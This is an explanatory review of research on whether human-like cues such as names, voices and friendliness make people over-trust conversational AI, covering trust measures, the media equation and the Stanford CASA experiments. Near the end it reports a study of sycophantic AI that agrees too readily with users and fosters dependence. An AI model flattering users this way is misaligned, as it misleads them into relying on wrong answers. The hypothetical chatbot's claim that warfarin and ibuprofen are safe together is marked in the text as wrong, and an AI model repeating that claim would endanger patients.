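# Do Human-Like Features Make People Trust Conversational AI? Gender Cues, the Media Equation and Over-Trust

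## What trust and human-likeness mean, and how each is measured

Conversational AI is software that people use by typing or speaking to it in ordinary language. It includes chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and the customer-service agents on company websites. Most of these systems have human features that they do not strictly need to function, such as a name, a voice that sounds male or female, the word "I" or a friendly manner. Designers often add these features because they believe people will trust the system more, and many critics object to them for the same reason. That belief comes partly from Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University, who argued in the 1990s that people respond to computers much as they do to other people, a claim known as the media equation.

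Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a sore back and types a question into a plain, unnamed system, asking whether he can take ibuprofen. It replies in one line that the two drugs are safe together. This is wrong, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Now suppose he typed the question into a system named Maya instead, and its reply opened with a greeting and a kind word about his back, then gave the same wrong answer.

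He might thank Maya, which would be a social response to a machine. He might also be readier to take the ibuprofen, which would be a sign of trust. Whether Maya deserves the extra trust depends on how often its answers are right, and here the answer is wrong in both versions. These are three separate questions: do people respond socially to machines, do human-like features raise trust, and is the added trust deserved? Answering yes to one does not mean the answer to the next is yes. People can be polite to a machine whose advice they would never take. They can also trust a machine more without good reason, as Liao and Sundar found in *Chat but Verify* with an assistant that gave false information in a conversational style.

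### Trust, reliance and over-trust

The vocabulary for trust in machines comes largely from research on autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. In short, trust is a willingness to depend on a system when a mistake would have bad consequences. Enjoying a chatbot's limericks doesn't require trust, because a mistake in one would do no harm.

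Reliance is behaviour. If the man takes the ibuprofen because of Maya's answer, he has relied on Maya, whatever he feels about it. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude (trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action (reliance) if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, apparently because asking an expert involved social barriers that asking AI did not. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, measured both trust and reliance in an experiment with 407 people. Those who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly relied more on the assistant but did not trust it more. Trust did predict reliance in that experiment, but not closely enough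 for researchers to use a measure of one as a measure of the other.

Over-trust is trust greater than a system's accuracy or purpose warrants. Lee and See's examples include the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The opposite failure is as real, and they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Between the two lies calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is. Lee and See added two refinements that suit chatbots well:

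- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a chatbot that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution.
- Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system, or to the right moment. A chatbot may deserve trust on recipes and much less on drug interactions.

On this view, neither more trust nor less trust is a goal in itself. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information from chatbots, notes that lowering trust may lead people to avoid a system altogether, even when it is right.

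Trust can also rest on different grounds. A patient may trust a surgeon's skill but doubt her reasons for recommending an operation. Lee and See drew on earlier work that named ability, integrity and benevolence as the grounds of trust between people, and matched these to what a machine does, how it works and why its designers built it. For chatbots, the important contrast is between trust in competence, the expectation that the answers will be right, and trust in goodwill, the expectation that the system or the company behind it has the user's interests at heart. A greeting and a kind word are at most evidence of goodwill, while Maya's mistake about ibuprofen is a failure of competence. Much of the worry about human-like design is that people who feel well treated will assume the answers are right and not check them.

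### Human-like cues and perceived human-likeness

A human-like cue is a feature that a designer can add or remove. Perceived human-likeness is how human a user then finds the system. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, draw much the same line, between cues and the human properties (intentions, beliefs, emotions) that people ascribe to a system. Ascribing such properties to something that is not human is anthropomorphism. The main kinds of cue are:

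- appearance, which can be a full animated face or no more than an icon beside the text
- a name
- gender, which usually arrives with a name, a face or a voice, and is therefore hard to vary alone
- voice, including its pitch and accent
- language, such as "I", "I think" or "I feel", slang and emojis
- sociability, meaning small talk, praise, sympathy and questions about the user.

Experimenters often change several human-like features at once. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a chatbot that combined a human emoji, the name Alex (or a local equivalent), informal wording and an uneven response speed. A second bundle of features combined warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. An effect of the first bundle could come from the name, the wording or the timing, and these can't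 be separated because they were changed together.

Adding a cue also doesn't guarantee that people will see a chatbot as more human. Participants whose chatbot had both bundles of cues rated it about 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than participants whose chatbot had neither, but the increase was not statistically significant in Egypt, India or Japan. Many studies don't vary the cues at all. They ask people how human a system seems and how much they trust it, and find that people who rate a system as more human also tend to trust it more. Seeming human may create trust, but a fluent, useful reply could equally make a system seem both more human and more trustworthy. Only an experiment that changes the cue and keeps the content of the answers fixed can separate these explanations.

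Perceived human-likeness also has several parts. In *The right kind of human-like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) collected responses from 373 people about text-based chatbots and sorted their perceptions into appearance, capacity and personality. They measured human-likeness both directly and indirectly, through more specific qualities. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. Appearance split into a global impression and a more specific impression of human-like features. Capacity split into four parts: the capacity to feel and desire, to communicate, to choose, and to think. Personality split into competence, warmth and morality. Ischen and colleagues recommend using direct and indirect measures together, since neither kind covers everything people mean by human-likeness.

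The form of the question also changes the result. In a separate study of 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had participants chat with a chatbot about everyday topics for about four minutes and then rate it on ten attributes. Three quarters rated it as "conscious". Yet when the same people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1%), whether the chatbot understood their perspective (24.4%) and how fast it responded (22.5%). Some of the 75% were probably responding more to the word on the scale than to anything they had noticed in the chat.

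Measures of human-likeness can also overlap with measures of trust. If "competent" and "moral" count as parts of human-likeness, and a trust questionnaire includes statements about reliability and integrity, the two scores will correlate partly because they measure some of the same things.

### Questionnaires, games and advice

Most research measures trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most common questionnaire dates from 2000 and has twelve statements, which *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) lists in full. Participants rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are meant to indicate trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system", and five are meant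 to indicate distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". One of the seven trust statements is "I am familiar with the system", which a person could also endorse about a system they distrust.

Researchers often reverse the five distrust scores and average all twelve scores into a single number. Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice by showing 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The ratings fitted separate trust and distrust scales much better than a single scale, so combining them isn't justified. A user can find a chatbot dependable and still be wary of it, and a single average doesn't show this.

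Other studies use a few questions of their own. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI, whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. Only the second question is clearly about competence. When a study reports "trust" without giving the wording, readers have to guess which kind it measured.

Economists prefer to measure trust by what people do with money. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' version of the trust game, the participant starts with 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and chooses how many to send to the chatbot. The experimenters triple that amount, the chatbot decides how much of the tripled sum to return, and the game ends after one round. A participant who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. The participant finishes with 130 points if the chatbot returns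 90, but only 40 if it returns nothing. Sending points pays only when the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number of points sent measures trust.

The game has real stakes, which is an advantage over a rating scale, but it mostly measures trust in the AI's goodwill, not in its knowledge of, say, drug interactions. The experimenters told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points, so anyone who sent it points was betting that it would share anyway. A friendly manner could make people believe more of the chatbot's medical answers without changing how they play the game, or the reverse.

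Advice-taking experiments come closer to the man with the sore back. The participant makes an estimate, sees the system's advice, and then gives a final estimate. The usual score is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a woman guesses that a bowl of rice has 100 calories, the chatbot's figure is 200, and she settles on 150. Her weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.5, meaning she moved halfway to the chatbot's figure. A score of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a score of 1 means she adopted it fully. If the advice equals her first guess, the formula divides by zero and that trial can't be used.

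Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, report that studies typically find a mean weight of advice of about 0.3, so people favour their own judgement. They add that this mean can mislead, because someone who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30% also averages 0.3 without ever compromising. In their own experiment, where 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange on a screen with a machine's help, averaging was the most common pattern. What people believe about the adviser also matters. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled data from 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, and 48% when it suggested it would be good.

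For yes-or-no questions, the equivalent is the switch fraction, which is how often people switch from their first answer to the system's. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that counting agreement alone is not enough, because people who agree with a system may already have thought the same thing.

Researchers often compare results across such different scales using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). A d of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, users sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot than to the least human-like one (d = 0.25), but the number of points they entrusted to the two in the trust game hardly differed (d = 0.002).

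### An example of over-trust

None of these measures of trust or advice-taking shows whether the trust was deserved. For that, researchers have to know which answers were right and count the right and wrong ones separately. For example, two imaginary chatbots might each answer 100 health questions and get 80 right.

| | Plain chatbot | Friendly chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that users follow | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
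| Wrong answers that users follow | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| All answers that users follow | 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

If following an answer is a sign of trust, people trust the friendly chatbot more, since they follow 96 of its answers and 80 of the plain chatbot's. They follow eight more right answers, but also eight more wrong ones. If a good decision means following a right answer or ignoring a wrong one, both groups make exactly 80 good decisions (70 + 10 with the plain chatbot and 78 + 2 with the friendly one). A company that tracked only the number of answers followed would call the friendly design a success, even though its users made no more good decisions.

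So the extra trust has replaced one kind of mistake with another. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Which is worse depends on the stakes, and for restaurant tips they may be about equally bad. With advice about warfarin and ibuprofen, over-reliance is worse, because a man who follows a wrong answer may end up in hospital, while one who ignores a right answer only loses some time at the pharmacy.

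Users of the plain chatbot were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They followed 87.5% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Users of the friendly chatbot followed almost all of both, at 97.5% and 90%. Following answers at a rate that matches the chatbot's accuracy would not be enough, since a person who followed 80 answers at random would still follow 16 wrong ones on average. Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Few researchers have measured it. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results covering 2018 onwards and found 22 papers that did so with objective counts.

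The accuracy in the example is roughly realistic, since researchers at Penn State found that AI responses to healthcare queries were nearly 76% accurate. The clean split between right and wrong answers is less realistic. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply can be partly correct, that people accept only some of it, and that its influence builds up over many exchanges with no single moment of decision. Questions about relationships or careers may have no correct answer. Where there is one, they suggest controlled studies with planted errors, in which researchers can compare how often people rely on an answer with how often it is correct.

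## Theories of why people treat machines socially, and what they predict about trust

The example assumed that people would trust the friendly chatbot more. For that to happen with a real chatbot, its greeting and name must somehow make people more likely to believe what it says about ibuprofen. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Reeves and Nass offered the best-known possible explanation, an evolutionary reason why people treat machines as they treat each other.

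### The evolutionary argument

Reeves and Nass argue that from the first Homo sapiens, about 200,000 years ago, until very recently, only people behaved socially. Anything that seemed to be talking to you was a person, and anything that seemed to rush at you really was rushing at you, so people gained little by checking. Reeves and Nass infer that the brain came to accept whatever seems real as real and has had no time to adapt to film, television and computers. People therefore respond socially to a machine with social cues before they have thought about what it is.

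If that is right, knowing that a computer isn't a person shouldn't help much, and neither should age or training. The participants in Reeves and Nass's best-known experiment used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, yet they still rated a computer more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when another computer asked. Simple cues should also be enough to prompt a social response. The computer in that experiment showed only text on a black-and-white screen, and a human voice didn't make people more polite. Reeves and Nass do allow that people can suppress a social response by thinking, as frightened viewers do when they repeat that it's only a movie. But this takes effort, tends to fail when people are tired or busy, and makes it hard for viewers to follow the plot.

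Reeves and Nass gathered their evidence by taking published findings about how people treat each other, such as that people like those who flatter them, and repeating the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. By 1996 they counted 35 studies, on television and pictures as well as computers. Researchers call the work on computers CASA, short for "computers are social actors".

When such an experiment succeeds, it shows that people follow a social rule with a machine, but not that evolution is the reason, because a habit learned in childhood and applied too widely would give the same result. The cause matters for predictions about chatbots because people can replace a learned habit within a few years, while evolution works far more slowly. Paul Dourish, a researcher at Apple who reviewed the book, accepted the results but not the conclusion. He thought the social rules were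 too broad and too detached from context. He also argued that if people follow a rule even with things they know can't think or be angry, psychologists may have misdescribed the rule.

### Mindlessness

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) propose a mechanism that doesn't depend on the evolutionary story. They took the concept of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Someone acting mindlessly notices a few familiar cues, follows the script that usually goes with them, and overlooks whatever doesn't fit. A script is a remembered routine, such as the one for ordering a beer in a bar. Computers offer many familiar cues because they use words, respond to what the user has just done, and do jobs that people used to do, such as teaching. The man who thanks Maya is following his script for being helped, without considering that Maya isn't a person.

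Nass and Moon's evidence includes studies of gender stereotypes, politeness and the returning of favours. In the oddest study, viewers who watched news on a set labelled "news television" rated the news more informative than viewers who saw the same segments on a set labelled "news and entertainment television". Nass and Moon treat this as a premature commitment, a judgement people form from a label and then fail to revisit. Dourish thought the viewers might simply have been applying what they knew about American broadcasting.

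Nass and Moon denied that this was anthropomorphism. They used the word narrowly, to mean a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that an object has human characteristics (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022, *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*). The participants in the politeness experiment held no such belief. When Reeves and Nass told them what the experiment had predicted, they all insisted that they would never change an answer to please a computer. Their behaviour therefore contradicted their beliefs, whereas the same behaviour would fit the beliefs of someone who sincerely thought the computer was a person.

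Part of this dispute is about what "anthropomorphism" means. In a 1992 talk, Nass himself described the effect as anthropomorphism in "computer-sophisticated individuals". In the wider sense, a person can anthropomorphise a computer without believing, on reflection, that it has human traits. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Sundar in which people explicitly denied treating an interactive website as human-like but still attributed personal qualities to it. Kim and Sundar called this mindless anthropomorphism.

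Another problem is that Reeves and Nass rule out make-believe partly because no participant reported it, even though they warn that people can't report accurately on their own social responses.

Mindlessness can also be used to explain opposite results. *The Media Equation and team formation* (Johnson and Gardner, 2007) describes an informal survey in which most computer users expected experienced people to be less likely to treat computers as human. An experiment on flattery by Johnson, Gardner and Wiles found the opposite. Experienced users were the ones who felt better after the computer praised them, tended to believe the praise, and judged the computer's performance more favourably. Johnson and Gardner suggest that practice makes people's responses more automatic. That may be right, but if experienced users had responded less, a defender of the theory could have said that their knowledge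 helped them avoid responding mindlessly. Nass and Moon conceded that CASA "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur".

### Whether users are really addressing the programmer

Reeves and Nass had evidence against an explanation that many people offer when they hear about these experiments, that people are polite to a computer only out of respect for its programmer. Participants who used two computers assumed that the same person had programmed both, but they weren't equally polite to the two machines, as they should have been if they were sparing the programmer's feelings.

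Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people using a computer normally have its programmer in mind. In one study, all participants had an identical session at a computer, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were interacting with the programmers of the software. If users already have the programmer in mind, this instruction should change nothing, but the two groups responded significantly differently. Another study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again the groups differed.

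The result counts against both the programmer explanation and the strictest reading of the media equation. If media equal real life, telling people that they are dealing with a human should make no difference. Other experiments also found a difference. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003) had people converse by text with a computer that gave scripted replies. Participants who believed that the replies came from a person in the next room did far more to build a relationship. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) kept an interviewer's behaviour constant and changed only its description, and people made more effort to engage or appease the interviewer described as human. Johnson and Gardner conclude that people apply the same kinds of social rule to computers as to each other, usually to a lesser degree, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the book's title but a better-supported one.

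Sundar and Nass's studies also leave open the possibility that people respond to a vague sense that somebody made the machine, because an explicit instruction probably makes them picture a programmer more vividly than they would unprompted. Dourish's comparison was with a reader who crumples up an annoying newspaper, which is hardly a response to the newspaper as a social actor. With a chatbot, the human presence in the background is likely to be a company. Hong and Sundar found in 2011 that users of cloud computing judged the system by its provider more than by the machine in front of them. Someone who regards Maya as the voice of a pharmacy chain may trust or distrust it for reasons unrelated to its name.

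### Why some people see a person and others a tool

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory in 2007 to explain why people attribute human characteristics to some things more than others, and why some people do it more. *Social Cognition Unbound*, a summary of this line of research, gives the factors their technical names:

- Elicited agent knowledge is what people know about humans and themselves, which they apply to other things when something brings it to mind. A face does this easily. Knowing how a system really works gives a person something else to reason with.
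- Effectance motivation is the wish to understand and control one's surroundings. It should matter most when a thing behaves unpredictably.
- Sociality motivation is the wish for company.

Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me* describes research on the need for company. Lonelier people were more likely to give human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so that its owner has to get up. That is only a correlation, but the researchers then used films and other cues to make people feel lonely, and these people attributed more sympathy and considerateness to animals.

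This theory concerns what people attribute to a machine, while CASA concerns how they behave towards it. The theory also suggests that a trait can make a machine seem more human while making it less trustworthy. For example, a chatbot whose answers vary for no obvious reason should seem more human, because its users need some way to make sense of it, even though the inconsistency is a good reason to trust it less.

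Dual-process accounts hold that social responses to machines can come from either fast, automatic thinking or slower deliberation. For example, a driver who names a car has usually decided to do so, but a user probably answers a computer's cheerful "hello" without deciding to. The evidence on which process dominates is mixed. Some people in one robot study laughed when the robot greeted them, which suggests that they had noticed something odd and were not responding automatically. Xu and colleagues analysed responses from 834 people using multidimensional scaling, which turns judgements of how much things differ into distances on a map. They found that mindlessness explained the pattern of differences between technologies in trustworthiness and social presence (the sense of being with another being) better than deliberate thought did. This is an inference from people's judgements, because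 the method can't measure what someone was thinking during a conversation.

If the automatic process matters most, human-like cues should have their largest effect on people who are hurried, tired or distracted. High stakes should weaken the effect, because they give people a reason to think. An experiment with nothing at stake could therefore overstate how much Maya's manner would influence a man who knows that mixing medicines can be dangerous, or understate its influence on a man whose back pain keeps him from thinking carefully.

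### Habits and cues specific to machines

The theories so far explain how people respond to machines by how they respond to other people. Sundar later drew attention to what people believe about machines themselves. His machine heuristic is a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and objective, and its unfavourable counterpart is the belief that they lack human judgement. Someone who holds the favourable belief may trust a plain system on drug interactions because it seems like a machine, and a sympathetic remark about his bad back could then reduce that trust. A human manner may increase trust when he wants advice about a quarrel with his brother, because he is then more likely to think of what machines lack.

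In *Building a Stronger CASA*, Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) argue that people have also had time to learn scripts for machines. When the Stanford experiments began, computers that behaved socially were a novelty, and people only had scripts for dealing with other people. The share of American households with a computer then rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016, and talking to devices became ordinary. Someone who says "timer, ten minutes" to a kitchen speaker, with no greeting or thanks, may be acting just as mindlessly as the polite users of the 1990s but following a different script.

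Learned scripts would explain why people's responses to machines change with exposure. Gambino and colleagues cite research in which children's social responses to robots declined over time, and a study whose participants did not trust a smartphone agent at first but came to trust it over two months of use. Cues that were present on the first day can't fully explain trust that developed weeks later. But until somebody identifies the scripts, researchers can attribute almost any behaviour, after the fact, to a script for people or a script for machines. Gambino and colleagues accept that identifying the scripts comes first, and recommend using long-term studies and open-ended questions to do it.

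They also point out that Nass and Moon said a machine needs "enough cues" to prompt a social response, but not how many are enough. Gambino and colleagues doubt that any universal threshold exists, though they are confident that a stapler with googly eyes has too few cues. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard and Xu (2021) address the problem by ranking cues as primary or secondary. The primary cues are faces, eye gaze, gestures, human-sounding voices and human or animal shapes, and any one of these should be enough to create social presence. Wording, size, movement and machine-sounding voices are secondary cues, which may help create social presence but don't guarantee it. They expect the quality of the cues to matter more than the number.

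On this ranking, a text chatbot seems likely to draw only a weak social response, because its name, its "I" and its small talk are all wording. That fits badly with Reeves and Nass's finding that people were as polite to text as to a voice. But Lombard and Xu also hold that responding to the user should be enough by itself to draw a social response, which would make a strong response to a text chatbot likely. They based the ranking on earlier findings, such as infants' sensitivity to facial expressions, and offer it as a set of propositions for others to test.

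Adding human-like features may also backfire. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as these become more human-like, until a robot is almost but not quite human and the warmth turns to revulsion. He called this dip the uncanny valley. Lombard and Xu regard the revulsion as evidence of strong social presence, because it shows how intensely people react to a machine that approaches human form. If they are right, people can have a strong social response to a machine and still want to get away from it. Mori was writing about robots with bodies, so it isn't obvious where a text chatbot would sit on his curve.

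### From social treatment to trust

Even if the media equation is entirely right, and people treat a chatbot exactly as they would treat a person, how they judge its advice still depends on the kind of person it resembles. People trust pharmacists on drug interactions, but they are wary of strangers, flatterers and anyone who has just been wrong. Both a good pharmacist and a salesman might offer a greeting and sympathy like Maya's.

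A designer who predicts that users will trust Maya more than the plain system has to assume that Maya's cues remind users of a kind of person they trust on this subject, and that they trust that kind of person more than a plain machine. Neither assumption is part of the media equation, and the machine heuristic gives some reason to doubt the second.

In some of CASA's own experiments, social rules made people believe a computer less. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early paper in the programme, reported that when computers did the praising, people found praise of others more valid than self-praise. By the same rule, people should discount a chatbot's claims about its own accuracy as they would a colleague's boasts. Johnson and Gardner cite another early result, that people thought a computer that criticised others was smarter than one that praised them. A friendly manner might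 therefore make a chatbot seem more likeable but less intelligent.

Johnson and Gardner's own experiment is a clearer case because it measured influence as well as opinion. They assigned 60 students to work alone, in a team of humans, or in a team that included a computer. Experienced computer users enjoyed the tasks more in either kind of team than alone. But those with a computer on their team rated its information lower than other experienced users did, felt less influenced by it, and moved their own ratings and rankings away from the computer's. Johnson and Gardner compare this to the "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. If so, treating the computer as a teammate reduced reliance on it. However, the comparison rests on small groups because only the experienced users showed the pattern.

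People can also be more sociable with a partner without liking them more. John Morkes, Hadyn Kernal and Nass found that people who thought they were joking with a human were more sociable and showed more mirth than people who thought they were joking with a computer, but liked their partner less. In E. J. Lee's research, people found a flattering computer more attractive as a companion than one that made generic comments, but became more suspicious of its claims.

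Some experiments do suggest that human-like cues raise trust. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Li Gong in which ratings of competence and trustworthiness rose steadily as on-screen characters became more human-like. Lombard and Xu report that in another of Lee's experiments, cartoon characters made a computer seem more trustworthy but did not strengthen people's social response to its flattery. Human-like cues may well raise trust in some settings, but experiments have to establish which ones, because the theory is compatible with either a rise or a fall.

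Definitions sometimes hide the gap between responding socially to a machine and trusting it. Xu and colleagues count perceived trustworthiness as a social response, alongside social presence, so a rise in trust is a social response by definition. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which people felt less responsible for a task when they shared it with a human-like robot than with a machine-like one, and take this as a sign of greater trust. It could be, but people also shift responsibility onto colleagues they don't trust, because there is someone else to blame.

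The table shows what each theory implies about trust. Several entries are extrapolations, because most of these theorists were trying to explain social responses and wrote less about trust.

| Theory | An added human-like cue | An experienced user | A gendered voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation and mindlessness | Prompts social treatment; trust depends on the kind of person it suggests | Responds as socially as a novice, perhaps more so | Triggers the stereotypes people apply to each other |
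| Three-factor theory | Makes the system seem more human, especially to lonely or puzzled users | Sees less of a person, knowing how the system works | Brings knowledge about people to mind, stereotypes included |
| Dual-process accounts | Has most effect on hurried or distracted users | May be on autopilot or may think more critically | Triggers stereotypes unless the user stops to think |
| Machine heuristic | May lower trust where users want objectivity | Depends on what experience has taught about machines | May make the system seem less neutral, whatever the gender |
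| Media-agent scripts | Has less effect once users have a routine for the system | Follows a script for machines | Matters less if the routine ignores it |
| Stronger and weaker cues | Has more effect if it is a face or human voice than if it is wording | Varies from person to person | Has a strong effect if it sounds human, a weaker one if it sounds synthetic |
| Uncanny valley | Helps until the system is almost human, then repels | No clear prediction | No prediction about gender; a nearly human voice might repel |

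## The Stanford experiments and the attempts to repeat them

Most of those theories came from a few dozen small experiments at Stanford. In nearly all of the experiments, the researchers took a published finding about how people treat each other and tested whether it still held when a computer replaced one of the people.

The recipe produces quick experiments with clear predictions, but most of them don't include a human partner for comparison. They can show that people follow a social rule with a computer, but not how strongly the same people would follow it with each other. Older experiments on people don't provide that comparison because, as Johnson and Gardner point out, their participants, settings and procedures were usually different too.

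In 2002 Jettmar and Nass did compare human and computer partners, and the two had opposite effects on confident participants. They did better than they did unmonitored when they thought a person was monitoring their work, and worse when they thought a computer was. Johnson and Gardner still count this as a social response, since people also perform worse in front of an audience at times. But the result fails the recipe's own test, which requires a computer to have the same effect as a person.

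### The politeness experiment

Reeves and Nass present an experiment on politeness as the prototype of their work. Someone who has eaten a disappointing dinner will usually admit it to a friend, but not to the host who asks how it was. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, predicted that people would show a computer the same courtesy, rating it more kindly when they answered questions about it on that computer than on another one.

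Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes the procedure in full:

1. The computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, for example that 43% of American teenagers kiss on the first date. Students marked how much they already knew about each one. They believed the computer was choosing from 1,000 facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20 in the same order.
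2. The computer set a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high-school prom date. The students thought these questions had correct answers, which they didn't.
3. The computer told every student that they had got the same eight questions right. It also praised its own teaching as it went through the questions, with comments such as "this computer performed extremely well".
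4. The students gave 21 ratings of how well adjectives such as "competent", "helpful", "friendly" and "fair" described the tutoring and the scoring. One group did this on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in a different room, and the third on paper.

The researchers had the computer praise itself so that the polite answer would be obvious. Otherwise, they tried to make it as impersonal as possible. It had no face or name, never mentioned feelings, and called itself "this computer" instead of "I".

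Students who rated the computer on the machine that had taught them gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10. Those who used the other machine gave it 4.5, and those who used paper also gave lower ratings than the first group. The first group's ratings also varied less from student to student (an average standard deviation of 2.0, against 2.5). The researchers had predicted this because they expected honest opinions to differ more than polite ones. They found the same pattern with a talking computer and with a text version.

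If the Stanford explanation is right, the extra points were white lies, and the students thought less of the computer than they told it. The experiment is therefore evidence about social behaviour and hardly any evidence about trust, even though some of the adjectives, such as "competent", "knowledgeable" and "accurate", look like measures of trust. It also can't show what a human-like cue does, because it varied where the students gave their ratings, not the computer's design.

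The politeness finding complicates measuring trust, because when a chatbot asks its own users whether they trust it, some may answer out of courtesy. *Voice-Based AI Feedback in Higher Education* (2026), a field study of AI systems that interview students, treats the finding as established and warns that an interviewer with more social presence could get more socially acceptable answers.

### Teammates, favours, flattery and voices

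In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) came much closer to measuring reliance. They gave 56 students the Desert Survival Problem, in which people imagine they are stranded in a desert and rank 12 items, such as a flashlight and a mirror, by their importance for survival. Each student ranked the items, saw the computer's ranking, exchanged comments with the computer about every item, and then ranked them again.

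The researchers varied team membership and evaluation independently. Some students were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", while others were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". In each group, some were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest were told that only their own work would count.

The team label had no effect on any outcome. The shared evaluation affected all seven, including how far students moved their final ranking towards the computer's. The published statistics imply a large difference on that outcome, about d = 0.9. Students who shared the computer's evaluation also thought its information was better, and scored higher on an index of openness to influence that included trust in its information and acceptance of its advice.

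This experiment measured both trust and acceptance of advice, and it found a substantial effect. But the students' trust rose because of a sentence about how the researchers would evaluate them, and the computers were equally human-like for all students. Students whose results depended on the computer's also had a practical reason to take its views seriously, whether or not they felt like its teammates.

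The extra reliance on the computer also had little basis. The computer produced its ranking by moving items in the student's own ranking by fixed amounts, for example from second place to fifth, so there was no reason to expect its ranking to be better.

Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people return favours to computers. In the experiment, 76 people used a computer to look for information they needed, and it gave half of them very useful results and the other half mediocre ones. A computer then displayed a request for help comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette to match human perception. Participants could stop whenever they liked. Half of them did this task on the computer they had just used, and the rest did it on an identical one.

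People who had received good help made an average of 11.0 comparisons if they stayed with the same computer and 5.9 if they moved to the other one. People who had received poor help made more mistakes for the same computer than for a new one, which Fogg and Nass call retaliation. These results show how much effort people made on the computer's behalf, but not whether they believed the search results.

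Two of Fogg and Nass's figures also need care. They report a t statistic of 14.60 for the number of comparisons, which would put the two groups nearly five standard deviations apart, an implausibly large difference. If the number is instead an F statistic, which is the square of t when there are two groups, the difference is about d = 1.2. They also report that people who returned the favour made fewer mistakes, but the figures they give, 4.47 against 3.19, are numbers of correct answers. If those are out of all the comparisons people made, the group that made more comparisons got a smaller share of them right.

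In another experiment, reported in *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattered group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work. They still felt better than the neutral group, and rated both their own performance and the computer more highly, much as the sincerely praised group did. These outcomes don't measure trust. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, report an effect on dependence with present-day systems, but the behaviour they studied includes agreeing too readily with users as well as complimenting them.

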